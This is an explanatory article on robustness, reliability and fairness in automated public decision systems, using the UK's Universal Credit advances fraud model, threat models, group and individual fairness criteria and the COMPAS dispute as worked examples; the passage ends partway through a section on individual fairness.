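# Adversarial robustness and fairness in automated public decisions

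## What do robustness, reliability and fairness mean in a public decision system?

Public bodies use statistical models to help decide whose benefit claim an official should check, which tax return to audit, whether a face matches the photograph on an identity document, and which jobseeker gets a place on a training scheme. Such a model learns patterns from past cases and uses them to turn the data on a new case into a prediction. The public body then acts on the prediction, usually through an official. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) lists such uses in criminal justice, child protection, tax, schools and public health.

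Governments and citizens expect these systems to be reliable, giving correct decisions consistently in ordinary use; robust, so that a cheat cannot easily get a wrong decision; and fair. The three words overlap in everyday speech and even in official standards. The differences are easiest to see by following a single claim.

### One claim, from application to retraining

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and screens requests with a machine-learning model. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes the process.

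Suppose a woman has just lost her job and asks for an advance to pay the rent. Her claim includes details she has declared, such as her earnings, her savings and who she lives with, and the benefit's computer system passes claim data to the model in real time. She could lie about those details. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) attributes more than £6 in every £10 that Universal Credit overpays through fraud to undeclared earnings, partners and savings. Organised crime also attacks benefit payments, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Others try to fool identity checks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool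 its checks for US state agencies in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits.

Officials can also corrupt the data. When Colombia let local officials see the formula that decided eligibility for a welfare programme, manipulation followed. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Camacho and Conover's estimate that it amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Honest errors at this stage are more ordinary. A claimant might enter her monthly pay in a field for weekly pay, or forget an old savings account.

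The model returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. Whoever builds the model can distort this step. DWP lists no outside supplier for its own model, but many agencies buy theirs, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a supplier can plant malicious code in a model or one of its components. A model can also be inaccurate without any attack if the population it was trained on differs from the population it is used on. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call this mismatch a distribution shift. Their example is a model that learned to predict unemployment from an older labour market and grows less accurate as the market changes.

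An agency can use a model's probability scores by setting a threshold and sending any request that scores above it to an official. Some agencies have no fixed threshold and check as many of the highest-scoring requests as their staff can handle, so a claimant's treatment depends partly on who else applied that week. Where there is a threshold, a manager could dishonestly raise it to make a backlog disappear, or might in good faith keep one that suited last year's claims. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) keeps the design of its model secret, citing an exemption in freedom-of-information law.

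An employee reviews the available information on each request that DWP's model classes as high risk, then approves or declines it. DWP mixes in randomly chosen requests and does not tell the employee a request's risk rating or whether the model picked it. These precautions could reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study of a child-welfare hotline in which less experienced call workers relied more on an algorithmic risk score than senior colleagues did. Despite DWP's precautions, an employee could still knowingly approve an accomplice's request, or misread a payslip even when taking care.

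Human review covers wrongly flagged requests more fully than missed fraud. An official looks at the requests that the model flags and can clear honest claimants. DWP approves other requests automatically, as its figures on delay show, so a fraudulent request with a low score reaches a caseworker only if it falls into the random selection or another control picks it out.

If the employee declines the request, the claimant can appeal in the ordinary way or ask again, and her underlying claim for Universal Credit continues. The right to ask again protects honest people, but it also lets a fraudster try again with altered details. An honest claimant with a good case can still lose out if she never appeals, and the wrong refusal then stays in the files and looks like a correct one.

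Those files matter because DWP trains the model on the outcomes of past requests. It retrains the model when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. A mistake at any earlier step can therefore enter the training data. If an agency investigates only the people its model flags, it finds fraud only among them, and the next model learns to flag more people like them. Predictive policing is the standard example. Police patrol the areas the model selects, make more arrests there whatever the true crime rate, and use those arrests to train the model again. DWP's randomly chosen requests partly remedy this, since they yield outcomes for people the model did not select. Comparing these requests with those the model selected, DWP reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection in 2024–25. However,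 officials still judge the outcomes, so a fraud they habitually miss would count as an honest request in both groups.

### Attack, accident and adaptation

DWP classifies wrong payments partly by intent. An overpayment counts as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on her entitlement, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without that evidence or suspicion, the same facts count as claimant error. Official error covers wrong payments that the department, a council or the tax authority caused by misjudging a case, acting late or failing to act, if no one outside those bodies materially contributed. The National Audit Office reports estimated overpayments for 2025–26 of £6.8 billion from fraud, £2.0 billion from claimant error and £1.1 billion from official error.

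These distinctions can be disputed. Since 2018–19 the auditor has objected that DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits when DWP's own records already show that income. Failure to consider other benefits led to £62 million of overpayments in 2025–26 across the benefits measured that year. DWP's headline estimate also excludes about £1 billion of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, paid to people whom DWP would not reasonably expect to know that they had to report an improvement in their condition. A model trained on officials' findings learns the officials' judgements about who was to blame.

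The data do not show intent either. An income figure that is £200 too low looks the same whether the claimant lied or mistyped, or a clerk entered it wrongly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, accordingly groups typing errors, measurement errors and deliberate attacks under robustness, and treats a successful attack as a symptom of a weakness that matters even when nobody is attacking. This is sound engineering, but a public body still needs to distinguish between these cases, because a liar may face prosecution, a person who mistyped needs a correction, and the victim of a clerk's mistake may be owed money. The European Union's AI Act also separates them, with one paragraph on errors and faults and another on adversarial and poisoning attacks, as *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024)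 shows in a table.

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct decisions under ordinary conditions, which include typing errors and missing documents but no attacker. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes a similar definition from an international standard that requires a reliable item to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. The same standard uses "robustness" broadly to mean maintaining performance in varied circumstances, which would include a recession or a new form. Adversarial robustness is narrower. It is how far a system's decisions hold when someone deliberately alters its inputs or training data within stated limits.

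Evasion is an attack on the input to a finished model. The masks at ID.me were an example. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man also used wigs to get fake driving licences past the company in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Crude methods can succeed. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which the real attackers cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

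Poisoning happens earlier, in the data from which the model learns. In a hypothetical case, a gang could file many harmless claims that share an unusual feature, wait until retraining has taught the model that the feature is safe, and then use it for fraud. Vassilev and colleagues document real cases involving a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-detection service, all of which kept updating themselves on material from outsiders. They consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A benefits model that learns from claimants' own cases gives an attacker a little of that control, though officials check claims before they are labelled.

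People often respond to a decision rule in ways that are deliberate but not an attack. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school admitted children on that basis, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread. The paper calls this "not dishonest or against the rules", but the number of books would no longer be a good predictor of how well a child does at school.

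Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game in two moves. The institution publishes a rule f. A person with features x, who knows the rule, may then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth +1 to her and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains her 2. If she would otherwise be rejected, she changes her features when the cheapest acceptable x′ costs less than 2. The institution wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original features, and has to choose f knowing that they will respond. Strategic manipulation means changing one's own recorded features, at some cost, to get a better decision from a known or guessed rule. It includes lawful changes, such as buying books, and unlawful ones, such as hiding income. The law affects the model only through the risk of punishment, which adds to the cost.

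This classical model assumes that a person's true qualification never changes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) relaxes that assumption, because a rule can also lead people to improve. A jobseeker who takes a course because certificates raise her score may gain only the certificate, or she may also become employable. Counting both results as gaming would punish people for doing what the policy was meant to encourage.

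### Threat models and the size of a safe margin

A claim that a system is robust or secure needs a threat model, because without one no test could refute it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A single applicant for an advance wants one payment, knows what the form asks and perhaps some rumours about what triggers a check, and can change only her own declarations. An organised group wants many payments, can compare the results of hundreds of requests and can invent whole households. A supplier might know the entire model and be able to rewrite it. A system that withstands the single applicant may still fail against the group.

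An attacker's goal also includes the direction of the error. A fraudster wants a high-risk request to be classified as low-risk, not the reverse. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless.

With the threat model fixed, the definition is short. Let x be the data on a claim, f(x) the decision, and D(x, x′) the distance between the data and an altered version x′. The decision is robust at x, within a budget ε, if

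f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A common choice of D is the largest change to any single feature, so that ε limits how far each one may move. To measure a whole system, Carlini and colleagues take the worst permitted alteration for each case and average the resulting loss:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε.

Here y is the correct answer and L is the penalty for a wrong one. Without the maximum, the formula gives the ordinary average error, a measure of reliability. The school books game has the same form, but with a limit on cost, c(x, x′) < 2, instead of distance.

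The robustness condition for a single claim requires only that the decision stay the same when the data changes slightly, so a system that refused everyone would meet it. The usual definition also assumes that a small change in the data does not change the correct answer. This is reasonable for the pixels of a photograph but often false in benefit law, where one more pound of income can put a household over a legal limit and should then change the decision.

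A small invented model makes the definition concrete. It scores each claim from two features, a and b, both between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6a + 0.3b

A claim that scores 0.5 or more goes to a caseworker. Suppose an applicant can alter each feature by at most 0.1 in either direction. She can then move the score by at most 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A claim with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 scores 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, so it goes to a caseworker. Its margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, is 0.04. If the applicant understates a as 0.6, the score falls to 0.48 and nobody looks at the claim. A claim with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 scores 0.69. The same applicant could lower that to 0.60 at best, so it would still go to the caseworker. In general, decisions with a margin of more than 0.09 are secure, and those closer to the threshold are not. Among the insecure decisions, a fraudster can move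 a claim from just above 0.5 to below it, while an honest applicant's mistake can push a claim from just below 0.5 into an investigation.

The band depends on the threat model as much as on the formula. If the agency takes *a* directly from tax records that the applicant cannot alter, she can change only *b*. She can then move the score by 0.03, so the claim at 0.54 becomes secure without any change to the model.

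The example also shows how much reliability and adversarial robustness can differ. Suppose honest mistakes shift a and b independently, each by a random amount spread evenly between −0.1 and +0.1. The claim at 0.54 then drops below the threshold about 17% of the time, but an applicant who knows the formula can push it below every time. The gap is wider for rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas an adversary looking for it may find it at once. Even a large test on ordinary cases is therefore little evidence of how a system will perform against a determined opponent.

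### Who bears the errors and the burdens

Every such system makes mistakes, and it burdens people even when it is right. Fairness, at its simplest, is about how those errors and burdens fall on different people. One person waits for money she is entitled to, another has to produce papers she does not have, and a third receives a payment in error and must later pay it back. DWP puts the median extra delay at one day for honest claimants whose advances the model flags and an official then approves, but whether a day matters to a claimant depends on, for example, when the rent is due.

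The choice of which errors to count favours some people over others. In 2025–26 claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion through their own errors, although they were eligible for the money. DWP reports this sum separately from its fraud and error statistics because claimants are not legally entitled to the higher amount until they report the relevant change or supply the evidence, a reason the National Audit Office accepts. But an agency that judged its models only by overpayments would overlook the mistakes that cost claimants money.

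The burdens a decision system places on people need a separate measure. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve a favourable decision must bear to obtain it. Statisticians have also defined several formal criteria for comparing error rates between groups, but these omit a good deal. NIST observes that a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or to those without good access to digital services.

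None of the three properties guarantees another. Hospitals and insurers have used predicted healthcare costs to judge which patients need extra care. Patients can hardly alter the billing records behind these scores, so evasion is difficult. But Black patients have lower medical spending than white patients with similar needs, and Obermeyer and colleagues, cited by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, found that scores based on expected cost significantly underestimated Black patients' risk. Better protection against tampering would not have corrected that error.

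A poverty questionnaire can have the opposite defect. Every household answers the same questions and the answers carry the same weights, which looks impartial. According to research that Björkegren and colleagues cite, after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey to appear less wealthy. If such answers decide who gets help, a household that tells the truth ranks as richer than an identical neighbour that under-reports what it owns.

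A low average error rate can hide a badly served minority. If a system errs in 1% of cases for 95% of the population and in 20% of cases for everyone else, its overall error rate is just under 2%. The British State Pension shows a somewhat similar pattern. DWP estimates that in 2025–26 it overpaid 0.2% of spending on the pension, the lowest rate of any of its benefits, and underpaid 0.3%. The largest cause of underpayment was gaps in people's National Insurance records. Of every £10 underpaid because of these gaps, £6 was mainly due to incomplete records from a scheme that protected the pensions of people who stayed at home to care for others between 1978 and 2010. The state never recorded all the years for some of these carers, and the government is now trying to identify them and invite them to apply for a correction.

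## Which fairness criteria exist, and why can they not all hold at once?

A model that flags claims for a fraud check can produce four outcomes. A true positive is a fraudulent claim that the model flags, and a false positive is an honest claim that it flags. A false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through, and a true negative is an honest claim that it lets through. Group fairness criteria compare these outcomes between groups, such as women and men or younger and older claimants.

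In an invented example, two groups each submit 1,000 claims. The base rate of fraud, meaning the share of claims that are fraudulent, is 10% in group A and 5% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the fraudulent claims, and half of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (fraud, flagged) | 60 | 30 |
| False negatives (fraud, not flagged) | 40 | 20 |
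| False positives (honest, flagged) | 60 | 30 |
| True negatives (honest, not flagged) | 840 | 920 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 12% | 6% |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |

### Five criteria and the complaints behind them

Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group, so it compares (TP + FP)/N, where N is the size of the group. The model in this example fails the criterion because it selects 12% of one group and 6% of the other. Demographic parity addresses the complaint that officials single out one community, which a residents' association can raise without knowing who committed fraud. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that an agency could satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly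 in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also point out that a perfect model can fail it, as one would here by flagging 100 claims in group A and 50 in group B.

Equal opportunity requires the true-positive rate, TP/(TP + FN), to be the same in each group. This rate is the share of real cases that the model finds. The criterion holds here because the rate is 60% in each group. When a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a training place, a complaint would come from a suitable candidate whom the model overlooked. In a fraud check, it is more likely to come from an auditor who suspects that cheats in one group escape detection more often.

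Equalized odds requires both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), to be equal across groups. The model flags 60 of the 900 honest claimants in group A (6.7%) and 30 of the 950 in group B (3.2%), so it does not meet this criterion. An honest claimant in group A, or a welfare adviser on her behalf, can object that her risk of a needless investigation is about twice that of an honest claimant in group B.

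Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be the same for each group. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Here it is 50% for each group, so predictive parity holds. If it did not, a flag would be weaker evidence against members of one group than against members of another. A flagged claimant's lawyer might raise this objection, as might the caseworkers who handle the false alarms.

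Calibration applies to the model's scores, before anyone sets a threshold. It requires, for example, that about 30% of the claims with a score of 0.3 in each group turn out to be fraudulent. The officials who read the scores have the most reason to insist on this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, those officials would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

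Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity. Suppose claims are flagged at a score of 0.5 or above, and every flagged claim scores either 0.5 or 0.9. If 80 of the 100 flagged claims in one group score 0.5, 58 of the 100 are fraudulent. If only 20 of the 100 flagged claims in the other group score 0.5, 82 of the 100 are fraudulent.

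A review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, sorts these criteria by what each holds fixed when comparing groups. Demographic parity holds nothing fixed. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare predictions for people with the same true outcome, while predictive parity compares true outcomes for people with the same prediction. The review contrasts all of them with individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for people who are alike in the relevant respects.

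### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The example meets equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalized odds, and no clever choice of threshold would cure this without giving something else up. The reason is arithmetic. Let p be the base rate in a group of N claims, and TPR and FPR the true-positive and false-positive rates. The group contains pN fraudulent claims, of which the model finds

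TP = TPR × pN.

By the definition of PPV, each true positive brings with it (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so

FP = TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − p)N honest claims gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false-positive rates are proportional to the odds of fraud, p/(1 − p). These odds are 1 to 9 in group A and 1 to 19 in group B, so an honest person in group A is 2.1 times as likely to face a check. The false-positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal, the model raises no false alarms, or it finds no fraud at all.

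Chouldechova, who published this identity, writes that a designer can give up equal true-positive rates, equal false-positive rates or equal predictive values. Each choice has a drawback in the example. Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 3.2% while keeping half its flags correct would mean finding only 28 of the 100 frauds there instead of 60. Alternatively, the agency could raise group B's rate to 6.7% by flagging another 33 honest people, which helps nobody and leaves only a third of that group's flags correct.

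Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They require calibration in each group. They also require honest claims to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and fraudulent claims the same average score, y. These two conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of frauds in it, since ten claims that each score 0.3 should contain three frauds. The average score therefore equals the base rate:

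(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

This equation also contains the odds of fraud, so if the two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy it for both only when y = 1 and x = 0. The model must then score every fraud at 1 and every honest claim at 0. The conditions therefore hold together only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Calibrated scores also cannot have the same average in both groups when base rates differ, which rules out a version of demographic parity. These results don't depend on how the scores are produced, so Kleinberg and colleagues apply them equally to human decision-makers.

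They also show that coming very close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. However, Chouldechova calculates that allowing predictive values to differ by 5 to 12.5 percentage points makes a wide range of error rates possible. In the fraud example, if 60% of group A's flags were right instead of 50%, and the model still found 60 frauds, the group's false-positive rate would fall from 6.7% to 4.4%. The model would need better information about group A to achieve this, which a new threshold alone would not provide.

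### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public through COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Broward County in Florida uses it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters matched the pretrial scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk.

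Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a high COMPAS score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that high scores were correct about equally often for both groups. ProPublica's figures support this, since 63% of high-scoring Black defendants and 59% of high-scoring white defendants were arrested again. Other researchers showed that the scores were also calibrated by race.

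ProPublica's and Northpointe's numbers were both correct. ProPublica had in effect tested for equalized odds and Northpointe for predictive parity, in a population where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, reported the new proofs.

Some gap in error rates was inevitable, but a different cutoff, or different cutoffs for the two groups, would have produced a different gap. The false-positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity shows that base rates contribute a factor of 1.6 and true-positive rates, which were 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white, contribute a factor of 1.4. The slightly better predictive value for Black defendants offsets part of this. Longer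 criminal records do not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova still found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values, on which Northpointe based its defence, but barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders.

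COMPAS was calibrated across races but not across sexes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who took the score at face value would have been too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason, and its Supreme Court has approved the practice.

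### Burdens and benefits

People who face a fraud check or a night in custody without having done anything wrong have the strongest complaint, so the false-positive rate is the natural thing to compare. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between innocent people in the two groups is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If a flag in the fraud example delays payment by ten days, the average delay for honest claimants is 0.67 days in group A and 0.32 days in group B.

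A place on a training scheme is a benefit, and the strongest complaint comes from someone who would have made good use of it but did not get it. This supports using equal opportunity as the criterion. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) also recommends it when false negatives are the greater concern. Demographic parity is also easier to defend for benefits. Chouldechova thinks it is well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

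The name "equal opportunity" can mislead an agency that runs fraud checks. Hardt, Price and Srebro defined it for cases where the positive outcome is an advantage, such as getting a loan, and it protects people who would repay. In a fraud model the positive outcome is an accusation, so equal true-positive rates mean only that the agency catches cheats at the same rate in each group. The example meets this criterion, yet honest people in group A still face twice the risk of being wrongly accused. To protect honest people as Hardt, Price and Srebro intended, the agency would have to equalise false-positive rates instead. Corbett-Davies and Goel, whose main example is detention before trial, describe equal opportunity as equal false-positive rates.

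The same risk label can be a burden in one office and a benefit in another. US federal probation officers use a risk score to decide who needs help to stay out of trouble, so a high score may bring support. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson 2019) argues for responding to risk with support more generally. A public body also has to decide how many wrongful burdens it will accept overall, before it compares groups. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Harkens 2019) describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used to sort arrested people by risk. Its designers preferred false positives to false negatives, so the tool put borderline cases in the higher category. As a result, someone who might have qualified for an out-of-court settlement could go to court instead. Harkens objects that the police settled this as a matter of policy, with little guidance from the law.

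### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that equalising error rates is the wrong goal. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and then holds everyone to the same standard, set by costs and benefits. If a fraud check costs £50 and stopping a fraud saves £500, any claim with a fraud risk above 10% is worth checking, whoever made it.

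Applying one threshold to everybody will usually produce unequal error rates, because the distribution of risk differs between groups. A false-positive rate depends on everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, but only cases close to the threshold show whether an agency applies the same standard to two groups. A higher false-positive rate may therefore reflect a harsher threshold or just a higher base rate. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

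Corbett-Davies and Goel work through the consequences with the Broward County data, this time for violent crime. In these data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. Suppose the right threshold is 25%, meaning society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise false-positive rates is then to detain white defendants above a risk of 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but the harms it describes fit only this order.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would stay in jail, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would go home. Since offenders mostly harm people in their own community, Black neighbourhoods would suffer more violence, and Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that both groups would be worse off.

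Worse predictions can also produce equal error rates. The two researchers deliberately made the scores of Black defendants less precise by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false-positive rate fell to the white level only once the scores were barely better than chance. Calibration does not prevent discrimination either. A bank that wanted to refuse Black applicants could score everybody by postcode alone, ignoring income. If Black and white residents of each postcode defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still turn away creditworthy people in poor districts.

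An expanded version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), extends the argument to college admissions, where imposing popular fairness criteria can produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also cite a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools.

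Hardt, Price and Srebro defend error-rate criteria because of the incentive they create. An agency that has to equalise error rates bears the loss of accuracy from its poor predictions, so it has a reason to collect better data on the group it understands least. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that unequal error rates do not show that the data are poor. Their model was slightly better at ranking Black defendants by risk than white defendants, yet it had a much higher false-positive rate for Black defendants. The incentive therefore makes sense only where a model predicts worse for one group, which an agency can check directly.

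Defenders of the single threshold concede that it assumes a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. A ten-day delay hurts a household without savings more than one with savings. If most households in one group have no savings, the cost-benefit reasoning behind the single threshold supports a higher threshold for that group. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) disputes the broader criticism that the formal criteria have no basis in established ideas of justice. It derives demographic parity, equalized odds and a form of predictive parity as special cases of equality of opportunity, as economists model it.

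Kleinberg and colleagues remark that innocent people in a higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. A single threshold may make the best use of the agency's staff and still place a disproportionate burden on honest claimants in group A. Chouldechova's formula suggests a way to reduce this disparity without changing the threshold. The gap in burden equals the size of the burden times the gap in false-positive rates, so cutting the delay from ten days to one would shrink the difference between honest people in the two groups by nine-tenths.

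### Fraud that nobody looked for

Except for demographic parity, every criterion here depends on knowing who committed fraud, which an agency normally learns only by checking claims. In the example, checking the 120 flagged claims in group A would show that 60 were fraudulent, so the agency could calculate the predictive value. Among the unflagged claims, it could not tell the 40 missed frauds from the 840 honest claims, so it could not calculate the true-positive or false-positive rate.

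Treating every unchecked claim as honest biases the records when groups are checked at different rates. Suppose two groups have the same fraud rate of 10%, and the agency randomly checks 300 of 1,000 claims in one group and 100 of 1,000 in the other. It records 30 frauds in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on those records would rate the first group three times as risky, and a calibration test against the same records would not reveal the error. Applying a single threshold to everyone would not correct it either, because the risk estimates differ even though the fraud rates are the same.

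Criminal justice data has the same problem. ProPublica could count only arrests, and according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people with no new arrest in the data must have offended again, and if the police catch offenders in one group more often, every comparison in the COMPAS dispute is off by an unknown amount. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same minor offence are often arrested at different rates. They report that some researchers predict only violent crime, believing that its records are less distorted.

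When a judge denies a defendant bail, nobody can observe whether he would have offended on release. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) call this a fundamental selection challenge and develop quasi-experimental methods to get round it, which use chance features of the real system that resemble a random trial.

A benefits agency can run the trial itself by checking some unflagged claims at random, much as DWP mixes randomly chosen requests into its caseworkers' queue. But a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the agency checked 200 of the 880 unflagged claims in group A, it should expect to find about nine frauds, which would imply 40 in all. By chance it might find only five, and estimate that it had missed about 20 frauds and had a true-positive rate of 75%. It might also find fourteen, and estimate about 60 missed frauds and a rate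 of 50%. For a small minority group, the agency would have to check a large share of all claims, most of them honest, to learn whether it was treating the group fairly.

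## When is robustness the same requirement as fairness?

An auditor can test individual fairness without knowing who committed fraud, which most group criteria require. She needs only the model and a measure of how similar two people are. Robustness tests also compare decisions on nearby inputs, and fairness researchers have borrowed many of their methods from security. But "nearby" can mean very different things in the two kinds of test.

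### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard mathematical form. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and let M(x) be the probabilities with which person x gets each possible outcome. The rule M is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

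Here D is the gap between two sets of probabilities. If the only outcomes are "check" and "no check", D is the difference between the two people's chances of a check. The condition on D is a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the output cannot change faster than the input. The robustness condition for a single claim is a cruder version, since it allows no change within a distance ε and any change beyond it.

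The invented fraud model from earlier uses score = 0.6a + 0.3b with a threshold of 0.5. Here, the distance d between two claimants is the larger of their differences in a and b. The claimant who scores 0.54 is certain to be checked, while a claimant with the same b but an a that is 0.1 lower scores 0.48 and is not checked. The distance between them is only 0.1, but their probabilities of being checked differ by 1, which breaks the condition. Any fixed threshold breaks it for people just on either side of the threshold.

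Dwork and colleagues therefore use lotteries. If the agency checked each claim with a probability equal to its score, the two neighbours would have chances of 54% and 48%, and the difference of 0.06 is within the permitted 0.1. No other pair could break the condition either, because the score never changes by more than 0.9 times the distance. The lottery also weakens manipulation. An applicant who can shift each feature by 0.1 lowers her chance of a check by at most nine percentage points, whereas under the threshold she might go from a certain check to none.

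The agency can find the best such lottery by solving a linear program. It states what it gains or loses by checking each person and adds one constraint for every pair. Suppose two claimants are 0.1 apart, and checking the first gains £200 on average while checking the second loses £50. The agency would like to check only the first. Under the constraint, its best option is to always check the first and check the second 90% of the time, for a gain of £155. If checking the second lost £250 instead, the best option would be to check the first 10% of the time and never check the second, for a gain of £20. Consistency can mean more checks on honest people or more missed fraud, depending on what the agency gains or loses from each check.

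Whether robustness and fairness are the same requirement depends on the choice of d, the measure of how alike two people are. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying this choice is among the hardest parts of their approach. They want d to be public and open to challenge, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. An easier option is to count two people as alike when all their non-sensitive details match. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this too permissive, because details such as a zip code can be highly correlated with ethnicity.

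### Changing a name or a postcode

Investigators of discrimination sometimes send out identical CVs under different names and compare the replies. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this kind of study into an optimisation problem. They choose "sensitive directions" in the data, such as the difference between two names, and use a distance d that ignores movement along them. An auditor then looks for the altered dataset on which the model does worst:

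max E_P[loss], over all datasets P with W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε.

Pₙ is the real data, and W is the average squared distance, measured by d, that the records have to move to become P. Changing a name adds nothing to W, but turning an unqualified applicant into a qualified one uses up the budget ε.

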